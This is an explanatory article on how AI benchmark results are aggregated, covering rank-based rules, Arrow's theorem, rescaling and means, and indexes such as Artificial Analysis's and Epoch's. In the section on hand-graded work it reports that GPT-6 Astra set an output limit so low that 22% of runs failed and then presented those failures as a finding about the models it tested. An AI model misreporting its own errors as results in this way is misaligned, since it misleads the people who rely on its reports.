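Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, tested a wider range of rules on MMTEB results from December 2025. They combined five ranking methods with three sets of weights to make 15 schemes. One method is an ordinary weighted sum, while others measure a model's distance from an ideal result or compare models in pairs. One set weights all datasets equally, and the other two derive their weights from the results, for example from how strongly a dataset's scores correlate with those of the other datasets.

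Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also varied which datasets they used, because some are nearly redundant. In French, for example, three of the four clustering datasets give highly correlated results. The researchers grouped such datasets, kept one from each group at random, and repeated the selection three times.

Only a few models stayed near the top throughout. The most consistent was llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which did well across categories in all five languages the study examined in depth (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish). Qwen3-Embedding-4B did so in three of them. The larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the most stable for classification in all five languages, but was less consistent across the other categories.

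The rankings also varied in how closely they matched the official leaderboard. The table gives the range of correlations for several categories.

| Category | Correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Classification | 0.93–0.97 |
| Matching translated sentences | 0.85–0.98 |
| Retrieval | 0.50–0.92 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.50–0.97 |
| Clustering, English only | 0.45–0.72 |

A correlation near 0.5 means that many models change rank, so a company choosing a model for retrieval has more reason to examine the weights than one choosing a model for classification.

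The evidence for stability has two limitations. First, some categories have very few datasets. German, Hindi and Spanish have one clustering dataset each, so all weights give the same result there. Second, the test of consistency across categories was fairly lenient because it counted how often a model reached the top ten. When Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted only first places, even the most consistent models led in just two of the nine categories. The study is therefore better evidence for a shortlist of strong models than for a single winner.

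### A ranking that holds

The reversal condition can also explain why a ranking is stable. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on health data from iPhones and Apple Watches. In one part, models predict 32 characteristics of the users, from age to sleep habits. The skill score measures how much a model reduces error compared with a simple linear model, so zero means no improvement.

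The table compares three of the eight methods. LSM-2 is a reimplementation of a Google model trained on wearable data, XGBoost combines decision trees, and MultiRocket extracts patterns from time series automatically. The row for weighting by task count was recalculated from the published domain scores.

| Domain | Tasks | LSM-2 | XGBoost | MultiRocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 2 | 41.1 | 47.1 | 27.7 |
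| Medical conditions and risk | 12 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −4.8 |
| Vitals and blood biomarkers | 8 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| Mental well-being | 5 | 1.6 | −6.7 | 1.6 |
| Sleep and lifestyle | 5 | 14.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Domains weighted equally (published) | | 16.5 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Domains weighted by task count | | 11.3 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The published overall score is the simple mean of the five domain scores, so the two demographic tasks together count as much as the 12 medical ones. Weighting the domains by their number of tasks lowers all three scores but leaves the eight methods in the same order.

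LSM-2 at least matches MultiRocket in every domain, so no domain weights can put MultiRocket ahead. XGBoost beats LSM-2 only in demographics, by 6 points. If the other four domains shared the remaining weight equally, demographics would need about 53% of the total weight, instead of the current 20%, for XGBoost to take the lead. XGBoost is still the better choice for a user who cares mainly about demographics.

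Schuetz and colleagues recalculated the skill scores with different reference models and different limits on extreme values for the benchmark's three parts, prediction, filling gaps in data, and forecasting. The best model and the top three stayed the same in all 27 combinations. Leaving out up to eight prediction tasks with rare outcomes did not change the order of the skill scores either.

Second place is less certain, because XGBoost has the higher skill score but MultiRocket has a slightly better average rank across tasks, 3.53 against 3.65. XGBoost's largest lead over MultiRocket is 19 points, in demographics, and an average rank barely reflects the size of that lead. The confidence intervals for the two average ranks overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which method has the better rank.

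### Rank-based rules

Average rank and the Borda count both replace scores with places. A model's average rank is the mean of its places across the levels or tasks. The Borda count gives a model M minus its place in points on each level or task, where M is the number of models, so the last model gets 0 points and the first gets M − 1. Both rules therefore order the models identically when there are no ties.

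These rules are attractive because a test with unusually large numbers can't dominate the result. Colombo and colleagues give a toy example with three systems and six tasks in which ranking by total score and ranking by places produce exactly opposite orders. One task has much larger values than the rest and largely determines the totals.

Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Reversing between two and five tasks was enough to make the mean's ranking mostly wrong. Their most robust rank-based rule, which applied the Borda count first within tasks and then across them, withstood about ten reversals. This is strong evidence that aggregating ranks instead of scores protects against a few badly distorted tests, although the data were simulated.

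On real leaderboards, the difference between ranks and means was smaller. Colombo and colleagues measured it with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on all of them.

| Benchmark | Systems | Correlation between mean-based and rank-based order | Approximate share of pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 | 4% |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 | 4–5% |
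| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 | 9% |

On each of the three benchmarks, the top system by mean score was also the top system by Borda count. But on XTREME, which tests language models across many languages, the system in third place by mean score fell to sixth by Borda count.

Rofin and colleagues found much less agreement, with correlations of 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE. They used only 30 GLUE systems, and the first seven were within a point of each other, so small changes could easily reorder them. That may explain part of the difference on GLUE, but the SuperGLUE samples were nearly the same size. The two studies therefore don't settle how often the choice between ranks and means matters.

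Rank-based rules also differ from one another. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under a rule that counts only first places, because people had the best results on several tasks.

These rules still require weights, because someone has to decide what gets a vote. If each task gets one vote, A beats B by three tasks, and the pooled average also puts A ahead. If each level gets one vote, the models tie, because A wins the easy level, B wins the hard level and neither wins the medium level. MMTEB gives each task one vote in its Borda count, so classification, with 43 of the 132 tasks in the multilingual benchmark, has about a third of the votes.

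### How a third model can swap the first two

A model's place depends on which other models take part. For example, when each level has one vote and only A and B are ranked, both have an average rank of 1.5. We then add either model D or model E, both of which are invented and weaker overall.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average rank with D added | Average rank with E added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
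| A | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| D | 85% | 40% | 5% | 2.67 | – |
| E | 70% | 40% | 25% | – | 2.67 |

D ranks between A and B on easy tasks, which pushes B down a place and leaves A in front. E ranks between them on hard tasks, which pushes A down a place and leaves B in front. Replacing D with E reverses the order of A and B, even though neither D nor E is competitive and A's and B's results have not changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting several weak models that rank between its main model and a rival.

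This happens with real models too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) averaged ranks over accuracy, response time and output length. On the world history questions of MMLU, Claude-3-Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. In the new average, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth.

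Gordienko and colleagues found such a swap in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. They were searching for swaps, so that figure shows how often one was possible, not how often a new model causes one.

Rofin and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of how often rankings change. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted the additions that changed the ranking. The table gives the average count over 50 runs.

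| Rule | Changes on GLUE (30 systems) | Changes on SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Borda count | 7.96 | 5.38 |
| Copeland rule | 2.76 | 0.90 |

The Copeland rule scores a system by the number of rivals it beats head-to-head minus the number that beat it. It was much more stable than the Borda count. The ranking by mean score never changed, because a system's mean doesn't depend on other systems' results.

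### What Arrow's theorem implies

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 is about turning several rankings into one. In an election the rankings come from voters, and in a benchmark they can come from levels, tasks or measures. With at least three models and at least two rankings, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
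- If every ranking puts one model above another, so does the final order.
- The final order of two models depends only on how each ranking orders those two.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why D and E can affect the order of A and B. Majority voting between pairs meets that condition but can break the first. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model wins one comparison by two measures to one and loses another, so there is no consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched combinations of three measures.

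Arrow's theorem does not apply to weighted averages, because they use the size of the differences between scores. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that one of Arrow's conditions rules out such information. A weighted average always produces a consistent order, and adding a new model can't reverse the order of two existing ones.

If model B's pass rate on hard tasks fell from 40% to 15%, B would still beat model A on the hard level and lose to it on the easy one, so the ranking on each level would stay the same. But B's equal-level average would drop from 56.7 to 48.3, below A's 50. A weighted average therefore breaks the third condition as Arrow stated it, though in a way many evaluators would want.

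Using the size of differences assumes that ten points on one level are comparable with ten points on another. That is often reasonable for pass rates on tasks of the same kind, but harder to defend for comparing accuracy with response time. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* acknowledges that different scales or difficulties may leave only the rankings usable. Arrow's theorem then becomes relevant.

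Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks with many tasks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The two conflict because diverse tasks rank models differently. If all tasks gave the same ranking, adding a model could never change the order of two existing models. D and E affect the order of A and B only because the easy and hard levels rank A and B differently.

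Gordienko and colleagues reply that the first condition is too strict. A benchmark only has to handle the combinations of rankings that real models produce, not every possible one, and these often follow a pattern. In one such pattern, called single-peaked, the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if small, fast models are at one end and large, accurate ones at the other, the fastest model may be near one end and the most accurate near the other. When rankings are single-peaked, majority voting produces no cycles.

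They looked for this pattern in results for 23 language models, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They identify two other patterns that prevent cycles, so majority voting may work in some of the remaining cases. But a benchmark builder can't assume that any of these patterns holds, and has to check the rankings again when new models or measures are added.

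## Combining different benchmarks into one index

An index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number. The weighted-average formula still applies, but ten points on a coding test count the same as ten points on a quiz, even though the quiz points may be much easier to gain. Some benchmarks don't produce percentages. An index builder therefore has to choose a scale for each benchmark and a type of mean, as well as the weights. Changing the scale or the type of mean can reverse a ranking.

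### Hidden weights

Suppose that models A and B and a third invented model, F, take the 100-task benchmark from the earlier sections and a science quiz. Their pooled averages on the 100-task benchmark are 70, 67 and 66, and their quiz scores are 50, 70 and 30. An index that weights the two benchmarks equally puts B first with 68.5, followed by A with 60 and F with 48.

The stated weights are equal, but the models' scores differ by up to 40 points on the quiz and only 4 on the 100-task benchmark. After weighting, those gaps become 20 and 2 index points, so the quiz has ten times as much influence on the ranking. In general, a benchmark's influence is roughly its stated weight multiplied by the spread of the models' scores.

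This hidden weight can be appropriate. If half of a user's tasks resemble the quiz, B's 20-point advantage there matters more than A's 3-point advantage elsewhere, and the simple mean correctly estimates the share of tasks each model would solve. But the spread of scores also depends on which questions the test includes. If every model solves the same 50 questions of a 100-question test, removing those questions doubles every difference between the models' percentage scores.

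### Rescaling the scores

Index builders can change hidden weights by rescaling each benchmark before averaging:

rescaled score = (score − L) / D

Subtracting L moves all models by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. Dividing by D can, because it changes the benchmark's weight from w to w/D. The common methods differ in their choice of L and D:

- Rescaling by range uses the lowest model's score as L and the distance from the lowest to the highest as D.
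- Rescaling by standard deviation uses the models' mean score as L and their standard deviation as D.
- Rescaling against chance uses the score from random guessing as L and the distance from there to a perfect score as D.

The table applies them to the example. Guessing scores 25 on the quiz, which has four options per question, and zero on the 100-task benchmark.

| Model | 100-task benchmark | Quiz | Simple mean | Rescaled by range | Rescaled by standard deviation | Rescaled against chance |
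|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 75 | +0.69 | 51.7 |
| B | 67 | 70 | 68.5 | 62.5 | +0.42 | 63.5 |
| F | 66 | 30 | 48 | 0 | −1.10 | 36.3 |

Rescaling by range or by standard deviation puts A ahead. Rescaling by range ranks the models as if the 100-task benchmark had 91% of the weight and the quiz 9%, and A leads whenever the 100-task benchmark has more than 87%. Rescaling against chance increases B's lead, because it widens the gaps between quiz scores by a third and leaves the 100-task scores unchanged.

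Equalising the spread has a serious drawback when models are close together, because it gives the most extra weight to the benchmark that distinguishes them least reliably. A's 3-point lead over B on the 100-task benchmark is about half the standard error of that lead, 5.8 points, yet rescaling by range turns the lead into 75 points out of 100.

The result also depends on which models are included. Suppose a weak model scores 26 on the 100-task benchmark and 30 on the quiz. Including it widens the range on the 100-task benchmark from 4 points to 44. B then leads A by 96.6 to 75, although neither model's results have changed. Rescaling by standard deviation can produce the same reversal. Rescaling against chance baselines avoids this problem because the baselines depend only on the test.

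### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

The type of mean determines how far a strong result can make up for a weak one. With weights wₖ and pass rates pₖ, the three common means are

arithmetic = Σ wₖpₖ

geometric = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

harmonic = 1 / Σ (wₖ/pₖ)

| Mean | A, equal levels | B, equal levels | A, weights by task count | B, weights by task count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 56.7 | 70 | 67 |
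| Geometric | 35.6 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Harmonic | 22.9 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 62.5 |

When the levels are weighted equally, B's lead grows from 6.7 points to 29.3 as the type of mean changes to penalize A's 10% on hard tasks more heavily. When they are weighted by task count, changing the type of mean reverses the ranking.

The geometric and harmonic means behave like averages whose weights depend on each model's results, so the stated weights don't show how much each level counts. When the levels are weighted equally, one extra point on the hard level adds nine times as much to model A's geometric mean as one extra point on the easy level, and 81 times as much to its harmonic mean. For model B, whose pass rates are closer together, the ratios are two and four.

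The three means measure different things. The arithmetic mean is the chance of solving one randomly drawn task. The geometric mean suits a job that fails if any part fails. If a job contains one task from each level and successes are independent, A completes it 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5% of the time and B 16%, and the geometric means are the cube roots of those chances. The harmonic mean suits repeated attempts. If A kept trying until it succeeded, it would need on average 1.1 attempts for an easy task, 2 for a medium one and 10 for a hard one. Its harmonic mean is therefore 3 successes in 13.1 attempts, or 22.9%. This calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which fits real models poorly because they tend to solve a given task on every attempt or on none.

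BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that Google DeepMind released in 2025, uses the harmonic mean for its headline score. Models need balanced results to score well because a very low pass rate on one task type pulls the whole score down.

The same property makes the harmonic mean sensitive to luck on levels with few tasks. If A had solved two hard tasks instead of one, its arithmetic mean would rise from 50 to 53.3 and its harmonic mean from 22.9 to 37. If it had solved none, its geometric and harmonic means would both be zero. A model with a true pass rate of 10% has a 35% chance of solving none of ten tasks. Evaluators can avoid zeros by adding one percentage point to every pass rate, but if A had solved no hard tasks, its harmonic mean would still be only 2.9.

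### Ratios to a reference system

Computer engineers argued about types of mean long before AI benchmarks became common. They measured how long machines took to run a set of programs, and often divided each time by a reference machine's time. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. An example from Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, shows the problem.

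| Program | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2's time divided by machine 1's | Machine 1's time divided by machine 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 | 0.1 |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1 | 1 |

With the arithmetic mean, whichever machine is not the reference looks about five times slower. With the geometric mean, the machines tie whichever one is the reference, because the geometric mean of a set of ratios always equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by the geometric mean of the denominators.

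Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Machine 1 takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and machine 2 takes 110, so anyone who needs both results waits about nine times as long with machine 1. He also reworked a weighted example from Fleming and Wallace's paper that compares three processors. One processor was the slowest by average running time (38 units, against 28 and 32) but the fastest by geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3).

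His rule is to use the arithmetic mean for times and the harmonic mean for speeds, because both reflect total time. He also says to divide by a reference only after averaging. The arithmetic mean of speeds can be badly wrong. In his example, it makes machine 1 look about nine times faster than machine 2.

Smith's objection is decisive if the benchmark programs represent a known workload, but weaker if they are only a sample of the programs people might run. Total time also implicitly gives program 2 much more weight, since that program takes 1,000 of machine 1's 1,001 seconds. An engineer who wants the typical speed ratio on other programs can reasonably prefer the geometric mean.

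The same problem affects AI scores when an evaluator divides them by another system's. A's pass rates are 1.125, 1 and 0.25 times B's, with a mean of 0.79, which makes B look 26% better. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 0.89, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.96, which makes B look 96% better. Pass rates already share a scale from 0 to 100%, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging them directly.

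### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine components in four categories, and each category has a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the number of tasks in each component and the component's weight. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

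| Category | Component | What it tests | Tasks | Weight | Weight of one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | 0.165% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 5% | 0.008% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real code | 132 | 15% | 0.114% |
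| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 66 | 10% | 0.152% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 70 | 15% | 0.214% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | 0.25% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and false answers | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

In the index, one CritPt problem counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. Weighting by task count would make little sense here, because it would give AA-Omniscience 58% of the weight and CritPt less than 1%. Giving the four categories equal shares is a judgement about what matters.

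AA-Briefcase also has a hidden weight. Its result is an Elo rating, calculated by comparing pairs of models. Elo has no natural zero or maximum, so the index needs a rule to convert the rating to the scale of the other scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had gained about 90 Elo points on this test. If the index converted the range from 0 to 2,000 Elo to a scale of 0 to 100, that gain would add 0.7 points to the index. If it converted the range from 1,000 to 2,000 Elo instead, the same gain would add 1.4 points with the same stated weight.

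With each model at its maximum effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon follows the top five with 50. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's trained parameters, and is unrelated to the weights in an index. Moonshot had said it would release Kimi but had not yet done so. The announcement includes enough scores to compare these models on benchmarks that make up half of the index's weight.

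| Component | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | 28 at most |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | 34 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | 37 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | 45 |
| Whole index | 100% | 58 | 57 | 46 |

Astra's CritPt score comes from its high effort setting, while its other scores come from the maximum setting, so calculations that use the CritPt score are approximate. Astra leads by 0.7 index points on these four components, and Opus must make up the difference on the other five.

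A modest change of weights could put Astra first. A one-point lead would disappear if 7% of the total weight moved from FrontierCode to CritPt, or if the science category rose from 25% of the index to about 35% and the other categories shrank in proportion. The published scores are rounded, so the true lead could be anywhere between zero and two points. Cancelling a two-point lead would mean raising science to about 42%.

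Sampling error casts further doubt on Opus's one-point lead. The four components alone could give Opus's score a standard error of up to 1.3 points, mostly because Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt have few tasks. Repeated attempts reduce this error somewhat, but the lead is still weak evidence that Opus would also lead on new tasks of the same kind. Opus's eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is much more secure.

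### When a new version changes the gap

In version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader by 12 points, while the best open-weight model in version 4.3 trailed by 3. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis added two benchmarks, replaced three with revised ones and removed three others, so the wider gap doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse.

About 11 of the 12 points in Opus's new lead over Kimi come from four components that are new or revised. Multiplying Opus's lead on each component by that component's weight gives at least 2.7 points from FrontierCode, 3.8 from Terminal-Bench-Science, 3.1 from HLE-Diamond and 1.6 from CritPt. The other half of the index contributes only about one point. Kimi ranks first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the four benchmarks that the new version kept.

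That is good evidence that the choice of tests drives the 12-point gap, but it doesn't show how much of the 9-point increase came from new tests and how much from new weights. Adding or removing a test also changes the weights, so the two changes overlap. Separating them as far as possible would require the old weights and both models' scores on the old components. Artificial Analysis could then change the tests while holding the category weights fixed, and change the weights afterwards. The result could still depend on which change came first.

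Revising a test can widen the gap between two models' scores even when their answers stay the same. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of CritPt's 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. If Opus and Kimi both solve all 30, their scores on the full set would be about 78% and 69%, a gap of 9 points instead of the 16 on the remaining 40. Dropping questions that the leading models have solved keeps a benchmark useful for telling them apart, but it also gives more weight to the questions where models differ.

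A new version of an index can also erase a model's lead. In September, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that published comparisons showed Claude Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61, based on an outdated version of an independent index. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well language models use external software tools, changed its weights as models mastered its easier tests. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models did very well on single requests but still had difficulty with memory, long tasks and decisions in changing situations.

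Version 4, from July 2025, moves the weight in that direction. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, it added an agentic category for web search and memory and changed the weights in the overall score. The agentic category counts for 40% and multi-turn conversations for 30%. Three groups of simpler tests count for 10% each. The first uses calls written by experts ("non-live"), the second uses calls contributed by users ("live"), and the third checks whether a model refrains from calling an irrelevant tool.

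The component scores on LLM Reference reproduce the overall scores if web search and memory each get half of the agentic weight. They also show how equal weights for the five groups would affect the overall scores.

| Model | Agentic | Multi-turn | Mean of the three simpler groups | Version 4 score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
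| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.2 | 58.9 | 82.1 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 77.2 | 55.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.9 | 44.6 | 82.6 | 52.1 | 65.5 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 29.1 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 51.4 | 64.9 |

GPT-5.2 beats Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Nanbeige4-3B under the official weights, but falls behind both when the groups count equally. It is far better at web search, while the other two are better at long conversations and most of the simpler tests. But the top six of the 12 models with published component scores keep their places under both sets of weights. The table shows the effect of the weights, but all of these models are older, so it doesn't show the current state of the field.

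The spread of scores in each category acts as a hidden weight, and here it reinforces the leaderboard's official emphasis on harder work. The 12 models differ by 44 points on the agentic category and by 40 on long conversations, but by only about 22 on each simpler group. The simpler groups have 30% of the stated weight, but only about 18% of the total after each weight is multiplied by its category's spread. A company that needs only single tool calls should therefore look at those results separately.

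### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, calculates an index without fixing weights in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying approach, which places the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

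C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks and the slope in place of a task's discrimination.

Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a table of models and benchmark results. Models don't have to take the same benchmarks as long as enough results overlap. If two models took different tests, Epoch can compare the difficulty of those tests using other models that took both. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in estimating its capability.

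The raw scale is arbitrary, so Epoch rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no margin of error because they are fixed by definition. Every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

Two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, illustrate the effect of the slope.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 |
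|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% |

Solving the formula for C turns a score into an estimate of capability. A score of 60% implies an ECI of about 150.5 on WeirdML but only 147.3 on ARC-AGI. The index combines many such estimates and gives more influence to the benchmarks that measure a particular model most precisely.

That influence can be approximated. In Epoch's formula for random variation, the noise in a score shrinks as the expected score p approaches 0 or 1. Dividing the squared slope of the curve by the variance of this noise gives

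influence ≈ α²p(1 − p) / 4σ²

where σ is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML on a model near 145. For a model at 166, ARC-AGI is almost saturated, with an expected score of about 99%, and WeirdML has roughly one and a half times its influence. The weights therefore change automatically as models improve, whereas Artificial Analysis has to release a new version.

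The method also has drawbacks. Epoch AI notes that values may shift slightly when new data arrive, even for models whose own results haven't changed. The method leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Nobody can choose the weights to fit a target mix of tasks, because a benchmark gains influence by separating models along the common scale, regardless of how much its tasks matter to a user.

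### One scale for many abilities

The ECI assumes that a single underlying capability explains most of the differences between models. In support, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are strong evidence for such a capability across the whole range of models, but weaker evidence for one among the leading models. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so any set that contains both old and new models will show high correlations.

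Leading models have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead comes from other benchmarks, including mathematics, where it scored 170, a record at the time. A software company that chose by overall ECI would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

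*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value can describe them for both groups. It therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. This can represent uneven skills better, but someone must again choose weights to compare two models.

Two indexes can also disagree about the same model. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Fable 5.1 and close behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, it scored eight points below Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. The scales differ, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable, but Gemini looks nearly equal to Opus 5.5 on the ECI and clearly behind it on the Artificial Analysis index.

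### Hand-graded work

Epoch has also compared its index with how models perform on its employees' own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch's staff graded the models' output by the standards they apply to each other. A score is the share of items on a grading list that the output satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

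In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a 65% score "is still a failed task", since a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The average may also overstate progress towards automation if models mainly satisfy the easier items on the list.

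*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on hand-graded work, and none met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the ECI, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

The ECI could still be a good summary of the benchmarks it includes. Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, while much of Epoch's work depends on judgement and on gathering the right context. The hand-graded sample is small (11 tasks in the October version) and represents one organisation. It is strong evidence that two models can nearly tie on an index and still differ greatly on a particular workload, but weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

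A different choice of work favours the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering.

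## How an aggregate score can overstate performance

A composite score overstates a model's performance if it is higher than the model would score on the target mix that readers think it describes. If no target is stated or implied, one average can be higher than another without overstating performance.

Suppose the builder of the invented benchmark adds 100 easy tasks, and model A solves 90% of them, the same share of easy tasks as before. A has now solved 160 of 200 tasks, so its pooled average rises from 70 to 80, while its equal-level average stays at 50. The benchmark is now 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, which matches the requests at the support desk in the first section. The new pooled average is therefore the right estimate for the support desk, and the old one was too low. But a buyer who assumes that the benchmark covers the three levels evenly would overestimate A's performance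 by 30 points.

### Raising a score without improving the model

Adding easy tasks is one of several ways to raise A's score without improving A. Each row of the table changes one thing about the original 100-task benchmark.

| Change | A's pooled average | A's equal-level average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 |
| 100 more easy tasks | 80 | 50 |
| A new level of 50 tasks that every model solves | 80 | 62.5 |
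| Four answer options per task, with guessing | 77.5 | 62.5 |
| Five crashed hard tasks left out | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Best of three runs on each level | about 75 | about 56 |

Weighting the levels equally protects only against the extra easy tasks.

Adding a saturated level, one that every model solves, raises all scores and shrinks the differences between them. With the new level, A's pooled lead over B falls from 3 points to 2, and B's equal-level lead over A falls from 6.7 points to 5.

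Guessing raises a model's score most on levels where it knows the fewest answers. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores k + (1 − k)/4. A would gain 2.5 points on the easy level and 22.5 on the hard one, so the equal-level average rises more than the pooled average. Some indexes remove this gain by rescaling scores so that chance performance counts as zero.

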